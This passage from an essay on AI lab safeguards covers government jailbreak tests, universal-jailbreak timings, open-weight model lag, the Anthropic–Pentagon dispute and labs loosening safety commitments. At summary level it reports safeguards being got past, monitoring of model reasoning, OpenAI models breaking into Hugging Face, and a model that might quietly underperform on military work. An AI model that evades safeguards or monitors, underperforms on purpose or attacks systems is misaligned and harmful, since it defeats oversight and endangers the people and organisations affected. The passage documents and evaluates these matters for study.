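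The first equilibrium depends on the lab wanting a fairly fixed amount of safety. Outside research can change that amount by making a safeguard cheaper or showing that it works. AI control may be an example. Delaney and colleagues found no papers on it from the three labs, and predicted that companies would take it up if outsiders showed it was promising. OpenAI now monitors its models' reasoning on a large scale. Outside research may have led the company to monitor more than it otherwise would have, although the break-in was a more obvious cause.

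The second equilibrium depends on a warning leading to a useful response. A government frightened by an incident could pass a good law, but it could also make a hasty decision or do nothing. A donor who declined to prevent a small incident would accept a definite harm for a political benefit that might never come.

Independent safety testing is worth funding even though labs already test their own models. Delaney and colleagues point out that a company has a reason to make its safety tests too easy, because it wants its models to pass. They recommend that governments and philanthropists support evaluations however much the companies spend on their own. Outside funding is valuable here mainly because it leaves evaluators free to report that a model has failed, so a lab can't replace it by running more tests itself.

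## Do the safeguards stop what they are meant to stop?

The charge of safety-washing depends heavily on whether the filters work, which even a complete budget would not show. If a filter withstands attacks by outsiders, a critic can still argue that the lab should have spent the money on alignment, but can hardly call the filter a pretence. If it works only in the lab's own tests, the critic has most of the evidence needed to call it safety-washing. A lab chooses the attacks, the judges and the pass mark in its own tests, so the more useful evidence comes from two government bodies that have themselves tried to get past the safeguards.

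### Four covert tests

In spring 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok without telling the companies. *Artificial Intelligence*, a GAO report dated 16 October 2026 and made public on 18 November, gives the results. After talking to experts, staff chose two kinds of attack: a homemade bomb meant to kill many people, and an attack on the electrical grid meant to damage the economy. They randomly assigned two platforms to each kind of attack and tested each platform once.

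All four platforms produced a plan that GAO judged feasible, each in under 12 hours. Two plans involved a vehicle bomb, and the other two involved attacks on the grid, one with drones and one with firearms. In every test the safeguards reacted by refusing, removing information or suspending the account, but GAO's staff got past them each time.

The same test results can look like success to the company being tested. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) quotes GAO's Kevin Walsh on a discussion of more than 300 of the agency's prompts. One company's representatives counted about a third of the responses as harmless answers, a third as refusals and a third as redirections towards something less harmful. By that count there were almost no failures, yet GAO got the information it was after.

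Repeated attempts may partly explain this. Anthropic reported that 4.4 percent of attempts succeeded against its first classifiers. At that rate, someone who makes 50 independent attempts has an 89 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, because a lab can close the account and an attacker can learn from each refusal. Still, a determined person can have a high chance of success even when each prompt is unlikely to work.

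GAO checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. Walsh said the experts confirmed that the explosives would detonate and that the attack on the grid would have an effect. This check is more demanding than an automatic grader, which testers in Anthropic's contest had learned to exploit.

Four tests are too few to measure how often the safeguards fail. If GAO's staff had only a 50% chance of succeeding in each test, they would still succeed in all four one time in sixteen. The tests can't rank the platforms either, because GAO tested each one only once, on one kind of attack, and didn't disclose which platform produced which plan. Anthropic objected to the comparison between models. All four companies said their products had improved since the spring, and the tests do predate Fable 5 and Astra.

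The information was not new either, but GAO says the platforms turned it into a plan within hours, when the work would otherwise have taken weeks or months. A better filter could mainly have delayed an attacker here, which matters much more with an impulsive attacker than with a patient one.

The choice of attacks also limits what the tests show about the labs' best safeguards. The strongest filters that labs have described mainly cover hacking and biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, so they probably don't cover a car bomb or a rifle fired at a substation. GAO's results are therefore weak evidence against the biology classifiers, but they are a good reason to ask a lab that advertises its weapons safeguards which weapons they cover.

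### How long an expert needs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how much skilled work it takes to defeat a safeguard, which is more informative than whether the safeguard can fail. With the companies' cooperation, its staff pose as attackers, look for a universal jailbreak and record the time they spend. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, says the staff have found a universal jailbreak for every system they have tested.

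Safeguards on some systems now take much longer to break. AISI compared two leading models, released six months apart, on requests for help with biological misuse. An expert got past the earlier model's safeguards in 10 minutes using a publicly known flaw. Getting past the later model's safeguards took more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new attack. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer.

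Protection is much weaker for other subjects. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reported AISI's figures as 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. AISI says this is because a classifier built for one subject doesn't protect the others, and because a subject with few innocent uses is easier to block without annoying customers. GAO's experience with bombs and substations fits this pattern.

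Safeguards vary as much between labs as between subjects. AISI found that, even among recent releases, basic, widely available jailbreaks worked on some systems, while others took specialists many hours to break. It attributes most of the difference to how much effort and money the company had spent on defences and which of its systems it chose to protect. More capable models were not reliably harder to attack. In data from a public competition, differences in capability accounted for only about 10 percent of the variation in robustness.

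This is the best evidence against the charge of safety-washing, at least for biology. An outside body tested the safeguards, found them much harder to break than before, and traced the improvement to work the companies had funded. The same evidence counts against a lab whose safeguards can be broken in minutes, since it suggests that the lab could have had better ones.

Seven hours is still only a working day, and well below the 33 hours or more that each successful participant spent on Anthropic's public challenge. AISI doesn't name the systems it tested, so the two figures may concern different filters. Its experts may also have had advantages that a criminal lacks. In 2025 OpenAI gave AISI unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, models with no guardrails, and access to internal monitoring models, according to CyberScoop. But only the first person to find a jailbreak has to spend the seven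 hours, and anyone they share it with can use it until the lab notices and closes it.

A lab that wanted only good publicity would have had little reason to let expert attackers test its safeguards. AISI's biology tests with OpenAI and Anthropic revealed dozens of vulnerabilities, and CyberScoop reported that government testers found one flaw so serious that Anthropic rebuilt its safeguards.

These timings cover models released up to October 2025, so they don't measure how well the newest safeguards hold. Expert hours may also become a poor measure, because in February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. When a computer searches for the jailbreak, the difficulty of an attack depends more on computing power than on a specialist's time. The labs have had most of a year to respond, and their own tests show improvement,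 but those results need outside confirmation.

Meanwhile, the capabilities that the safeguards must block have grown. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a test on a simulated company network. Staff built the network, had its security design reviewed, and deliberately planted no way in. Both models broke into it with their cyber safeguards switched off. The result shows what capabilities a customer who got past the safeguards might have, but not what an ordinary customer could do with the safeguards on.

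### Models that anyone can download

Safeguards on a lab's own service can't stop people from using an open-weight model instead. If someone finds a flaw in that model's safeguards, the developer can't fix the copies people have already downloaded. Davies reported that open-weight models were about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

A developer can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by removing it from the training data. In October 2026, AISI reported that this method worked in open-weight models of proteins and left their other abilities largely intact, but that further training could undo it in some cases.

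A closed lab's filter can therefore withhold only what its model adds to the best open-weight one. Researchers measure that difference as a lag, which is how long ago the best closed models reached the scores that open-weight models get now. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for Epoch AI, estimated the lag in hacking ability in October 2026. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) estimated it for general ability on 3 December.

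| Estimate | Ability compared | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, most of 2025 | Hacking | Leading models of the time | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Amazon Ergo | 177 days |

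Barry's figure and Raschka's lower one come from different tests, so the gap between them doesn't mean that open-weight models caught up by three months in a few weeks. AISI's two figures are easier to compare, and they suggest that open-weight models' lag in hacking shrank between 2025 and mid-2026.

Safeguards can give defenders time to prepare, which AISI calls an "adaptation buffer". For example, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, and some defenders got early access. If an open-weight model took six or seven months to match its hacking ability, those defenders had until October or November to find and fix flaws before anyone could download a model that was as good at hacking.

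The value of those months depends on how fast defenders work. If they fix 15 percent of the remaining serious flaws each month, 61 percent are left after three months and 38 percent after six. Halving the buffer from six months to three would therefore leave attackers with about 1.6 times as many flaws to use.

Fixing a flaw can also help attackers, because the published fix shows them where the flaw was. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) describes a test in which GLM-5.3 turned fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before the updates had reached users. It did this for six releases, at about $1,000 each. So defenders need time to speed up their updates as well as to find flaws.

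There are signs that defenders are using the time and that it is barely enough. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a rush of critical vulnerability disclosures in October. More people were working to fix the vulnerabilities, and the specialists who respond to attacks were reportedly strained. Lambert thought this "seems like the system working".

A delay of a few months would help less against a biological attack. Regulators approved the first Covid-19 vaccines almost eleven months after the virus's genetic sequence was published, longer than any of the lags measured in 2026. A delay would help mainly if governments used it to prepare, for instance by improving disease surveillance.

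The buffer also protects only against attackers who can't get past the closed model's safeguards. A group with an expert who can spend a day or two breaking them may get the newest model's help at once, while a novice probably has to wait for an open-weight model to catch up. This is only a partial failure of the safeguards, because the labs' thresholds for biological and chemical weapons are largely about novices.

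### From blocked requests to prevented harm

A lab's published success rate indicates fairly well how much trouble a similar attacker would have with the same filter, but it is a poor measure of how much harm the filter prevents, because that also depends on what people do after a refusal.

An invented example shows the difference. Suppose that 1,000 people a year ask a model for help with a serious crime. If the model helps them all, 20 will carry out the crime, compared with 16 if they all use a weaker open-weight model and 10 if they use no AI. A filter blocks 950 of the 1,000. If those 950 have no other AI to turn to, the expected number of crimes falls from 20 to 10.5. If they all switch to the open-weight model, it falls only to 16.2. The lab can truthfully report that it blocked 95 percent in both cases, even though the filter prevents fewer crimes as open-weight models improve.

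Public records of AI incidents aren't yet enough to show which case is closer to the truth. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) lists attacks in which criminals used AI, but the agency compiled the examples from industry reporting. In one from February 2026, an attacker with little skill used several commercial AI services to exploit stolen passwords, so no single lab's logs would have contained the whole attack.

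Another weakness of databases built from news stories is that they can include tests as well as criminal misuse. OECD's *AI Chatbots Provide Instructions for Creating Biological Weapons* (2026), an entry in the organisation's monitor of AI incidents and hazards, describes experts who got such instructions from chatbots and documented them. Such tests are worth recording, but they make the number of entries an unreliable measure of harm.

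A useful record would start from serious crimes and work backwards. For each crime, investigators would note which models the attacker tried, what help each gave, whether a safeguard intervened, and what the attacker did next. A public body would probably have to compile the record, since this would require logs from competing labs and evidence from seized computers. The seized computers are needed because a criminal who runs an open-weight model on their own computer leaves no logs with any lab.

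With such a record, researchers could study what happens when a lab changes its safeguards, as Anthropic did when it loosened its cyber safeguards in September 2026. If hacking with Claude then rose while hacking with other models stayed level, the stricter safeguards had probably been preventing attacks. If hacking with other models fell by as much as hacking with Claude rose, the stricter safeguards had mostly been sending attackers to those models.

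This method won't work for the rarest and worst attacks. Even if they happened about once a year on average, three years could pass without one by chance, so the absence of a catastrophe doesn't prove that a lab's filter works. Aviation regulators have a similar problem with crashes, so they collect reports of near misses. The equivalent for AI would be cases where a model refused someone who had a real plan and some means of carrying it out, and investigators could trace what that person did next.

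## Do labs keep safeguards that lose them money?

If incentives are the only reason labs have safeguards, they should weaken any that lose them sales, but some of these should survive if the people running the lab also care about the harm itself. This test is imperfect, because a lab might keep an unprofitable safeguard to please its staff, or drop one after learning that it did little good. It works best where a lab knew in advance what it would lose and could easily have dropped the safeguard. Anthropic was in that position in February 2026, when the Pentagon demanded that it lift two restrictions on how the military could use Claude.

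### The Pentagon's ultimatum

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out a history that is largely undisputed. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon had given Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025, the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Throughout, Anthropic's terms prohibited the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without human involvement.

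That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but refused to give up its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its terms for the military were looser than its ordinary ones anyway, and by January 2026 they allowed offensive cyber operations.

On 24 February Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave Dario Amodei until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth said, he would label it a "supply chain risk" and stop it from working with the Pentagon, its contractors or any other agency. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to make the company supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused two days later, pointing out that Hegseth was treating Anthropic as a danger to national security in one threat and as essential in the other.

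Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, defended the limit on mass surveillance on principle and the limit on fully autonomous weapons mainly on practical grounds. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. He thought fully autonomous weapons might one day prove critical to national defence, but that current models were too unreliable to run them, and he offered to help with research to improve them.

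DW quoted the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, as saying that the military had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted was illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. If so, the two limits would have ruled out little that the military wanted to do, and the argument was about who should set them. Hegseth had told Amodei that no supplier would have a veto over the department.

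On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the supply chain label and said that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Anthropic received formal notice on 4 March. That morning Emil Michael, the official who had been negotiating with Amodei, emailed him a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

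### What the refusal cost

The contract was worth at most a little over two days of Anthropic's average revenue in the first half of 2026, but the ban on contractors was much more serious. Anthropic told the US District Court that the full set of measures could cut its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients by 50 to 100 percent, and its total revenue for 2026 by "multiple billions of dollars". More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the label. One partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

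By September Anthropic was saying that the label had already cost it billions in business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). A company suing over its losses has reason to make them sound large. In March, Amodei had reassured customers that the "vast majority" of them were unaffected (*Where things stand with the Department of War*, 2026). Both statements could be true, because the formal letter was much narrower than Hegseth's announcement, but nobody outside the company can tell how much business it lost.

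Refusing may also have benefited Anthropic. Hegseth called its position "corporate virtue-signaling". Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a court brief supporting the company, which suggests that its stand may have helped it recruit. But such goodwill is unlikely to be worth billions of dollars. Anthropic also knew about the threat to its other business when it refused, and could have ended the dispute by signing. This is the best evidence that conviction affects what at least one lab will pay for.

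OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours. In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei called the "safety layer" OpenAI had reportedly agreed with the Pentagon "safety theater", so the head of one lab was accusing another of something very close to safety-washing. He later apologised for the tone and said the memo didn't reflect his considered views.

Amodei also says that Anthropic gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. This is weaker evidence of conviction, because the policy also kept Claude away from possible competitors and suited a government that wanted to slow Chinese AI.

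### What the courts have decided

Hegseth had used two different procurement laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. In San Francisco, Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. The law in her case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", and she thought officials could hardly have believed Anthropic was a saboteur when they kept negotiating with the company and then discussed using its newest model.

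The federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result under the other law. It refused to suspend the label in April and upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September. This law covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate a product so that it fails to work. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as saying that the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for rejecting a contract term, not for its views on regulation.

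On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought in late November that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the label stands under only one of the two laws.

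Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented from the ruling in Washington, warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would also have to accept the secretary's demands or risk becoming a designated threat. If she is right, a lab that insists on limits on military use can expect to lose much more than the contract.

### Why a contract clause differs from a filter

Labs filter requests from the public because they don't know who is asking, but Anthropic knew who its military customer was and was trying to limit what a lawful authority could do. The Pentagon didn't accept that any lawful use could count as misuse.

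The two kinds of safeguard are also enforced differently. A classifier can block an answer, but the US District Court called Anthropic's limits on the military "purely contractual". Anthropic can't see the Pentagon's prompts or switch off a model the Pentagon is running. The national security version of Claude has a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the monitor can't intervene. If an official had used Claude for mass surveillance, the company might never have found out. The limits could still have had some effect, because officials who ignored them would have been breaking a contract, and a whistleblower could have reported the breach.

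How much a lab gives up for a safeguard is evidence of how much the lab cares, but not of how much protection the safeguard provides. Anthropic risked billions of dollars for a safeguard it couldn't enforce, while its biology classifiers cost little to run and demonstrably stop attacks.

A lab can also loosen a filter slightly and keep most of the protection. A customer who demands "all lawful uses" leaves much less room for compromise, though Anthropic did compromise by giving up its other restrictions.

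The appeals court thought the difference was less clear-cut. Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, so it could in principle build its objections into the model, and the majority wrote that the Pentagon couldn't rely on systems "trapped in amber". Lin had noted that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before using it. Those tests would probably reveal a model that openly refused military work, but might miss one that did it slightly badly.

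### Holding back Mythos

Anthropic was fighting the label in court when it announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. It gave access only to the defenders in Project Glasswing, citing the model's skill at hacking. The public and most paying customers had to wait about nine weeks for Fable 5.

The simplest reading is that Anthropic was being cautious. That explains why it gave the model to organisations that could use it to fix flaws before attackers found them, and why it added new filters for the general release, even though they were broad enough to annoy customers.

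A more cynical reading is that it was publicity, since calling a product too dangerous to sell is effective advertising. That could be true even if the danger is real. The announcement did improve Anthropic's position in Washington. The company had briefed senior officials before anyone outside had access, and on 17 April Amodei held talks at the White House that Anthropic called "productive and constructive". News reports around then said that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using Mythos, although Trump had told every agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported that in May the government defended the label in court while it was working out how to adopt the model. But the attention also hurt Anthropic, because the same hacking ability led officials to force its next models off the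 market in June.

A third possibility is that Anthropic held Mythos back because it lacked the computing power to serve it widely. A very large model is expensive to run, and Anthropic was already short of capacity. If it couldn't have served the public anyway, it gave up little revenue by restricting access. But a shortage doesn't explain why it chose customers for their defensive work instead of raising the price until demand fell, or why it offered national security customers free help securing critical software. The wider release in June doesn't show whether capacity was the reason, because Fable 5 was a later model and may have been cheaper to run.

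These readings are compatible. Caution best explains the choice of customers, and a shortage of computing power would have reduced the revenue lost by being cautious. The episode is therefore weaker evidence of conviction than the Pentagon dispute, in which Anthropic had a paying customer it could already serve.

### The promises that labs loosened

Anthropic's new scaling policy took effect on 24 February 2026, the same day Hegseth delivered his ultimatum. The timing was probably a coincidence, but the company gave up one costly promise and stood by two costly restrictions in the same week.

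Anthropic gave up its promise to pause if the required protections weren't ready. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says Anthropic "cannot commit to following" the recommendations "unilaterally". The stated reason is a "collective action problem": if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. According to Semafor, an executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

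Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it withdrew the promise before it had to keep it. There are signs that it was getting closer to that point. On 10 February, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Crossing the threshold would have obliged the company to show how it had dealt with the most immediate risks from a misaligned model. Anthropic did part of this anyway by publishing a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, as it had promised to do for stronger models. Two weeks later, it dropped the penalty for falling short.

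Anthropic had never fully defined the protections for its higher levels, so it could have kept the promise on paper and made it easy to meet. It says it rejected that option because it would have undermined the policy's intended spirit. That counts in its favour, since a company interested only in appearances would have found the option attractive. In April it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that appropriate. But any company has that freedom, and the old promise was valuable because it removed some of Anthropic's discretion.

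The *Wall Street Journal* ran a headline that Anthropic had dialled back its safety commitments, and attributed the change to competitive pressure. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz writes that this leaves a lot out but "doesn't seem wrong". He adds that many observers now expect some effort from Anthropic, but "nothing that would much interfere with business plans". Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms two days after the policy took effect is a clear counterexample, although turning down a customer is much less drastic than halting development.

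OpenAI had already made its own commitments more flexible in April 2025, when it revised its Preparedness Framework to say that it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Its stated reason is that such a release would raise the risk to the world whatever OpenAI did, so its own safeguards would achieve less. Under the framework, OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that it doesn't meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

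The argument is reasonable for a single model, because blocking instructions for a weapon prevents little harm if a rival already gives them away. But if every lab adopted such a clause, one careless release could lower standards across the industry, and each lab could truthfully say that it had added little to the risk.

The same version removed persuasion from the dangers that OpenAI formally tracks. OpenAI wanted the framework to cover abilities that could cause severe harm, which it defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, its limits on political campaigning and its investigations of influence operations.

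OpenAI may also have had a commercial reason. The ability to persuade also makes a model good at writing advertisements and sales emails, so a strict limit would have affected far more customers than a filter on nerve agents does. The harm from persuasion also tends to be gradual, scattered and hard to trace to one company. This doesn't show that OpenAI's stated reason was false, but we would expect a lab guided by sales to drop this kind of danger.

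### When safeguards turned investigators away

False refusals can harm the people that safeguards are supposed to protect. In July 2026, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face's investigators wanted to use AI to analyse the attack. The hosted models they tried, which run on their developers' computers behind safeguards, refused to help, so the investigators used a Chinese open-weight model instead.

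The refusals are understandable because a classifier may receive the same text from an investigator as from a criminal asking for help with an attack. Someone investigating a break-in has to show the model the intruder's commands and malicious code and ask what they do. The defenders were subject to the stricter safeguards meant for the public, while the models that attacked Hugging Face had been running with weaker ones.

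The labs immediately lost a few sales. They could lose more over time, because a security team that has learned to use an open-weight model in an emergency may keep using it. Chinese developers gain customers in a field where American officials particularly want American companies to lead, and no American lab can monitor the work for misuse.

The changes OpenAI described in August dealt mainly with how it trains and monitors its own models. They should make another break-in less likely, but they wouldn't help an investigator whose request a filter had blocked. OpenAI's Daybreak programme offers vetted security teams broader access, but a team that first applies during an attack will have to wait while the company checks it. Hospitals and software companies would therefore benefit from applying before they need access.

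Refusals are easier to fix when the customer is known and important. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to make the model suitable for the agency's work. A small security firm with the same complaint would have had less influence. But widespread complaints can have an effect, and in September 2026 Anthropic loosened Fable's cyber safeguards for everyone.

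### The cases side by side

| Safeguard | Cost to the lab | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's other limits on military use | Pentagon business | Anthropic agreed to drop most of them |
| Its limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons | A contract worth up to $200 million, and by its own account billions in other business | Kept |
| Its ban on firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party | Several hundred million dollars, by its own account | Kept |
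| Withholding Mythos-level models from the public | About nine weeks of wider sales, or less if computing power was short | Ended when new safeguards were ready |
| Fable's strict cyber filters | Customers' complaints and blocked work | Loosened |
| Anthropic's commitment to pause | Possibly its place among the leading labs | Removed before it applied |
| OpenAI's safeguards for high-risk models | Sales to a less careful rival | Kept, but OpenAI may relax them if a rival does |
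| OpenAI's tracking of persuasion | Tests, and possible limits on a widely used ability | Moved to other policies |

Incentives explain most of the cases in the table. Labs usually loosened a safeguard when it annoyed customers or threatened to put the lab behind a rival. But incentives alone don't explain why Anthropic refused the Pentagon, so the theory that they explain every case is false.

The restrictions that Anthropic kept were narrow, and it could survive losing the customers who objected to them. A long pause might have ended its position as a leading lab, and the resulting losses had no upper limit. Anthropic seems to have been willing to lose some money for safeguards it believed in, but keeping its promise to pause looked likely to lose it more than it would accept.

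This evidence covers only two companies and only decisions that became public. The table therefore leaves out any safeguard that a lab privately decided not to build because it would cost too much.

The costly restrictions that survived also concern how customers use a model. The promise to pause had covered dangers from the models themselves as well. OpenAI bore significant costs and delays when it paused part of its training in the summer of 2026, but this was after its models had attacked another company, when continuing would have been hard to defend. None of these cases is an example of a lab keeping an expensive protection against misalignment before an incident forced it to act.
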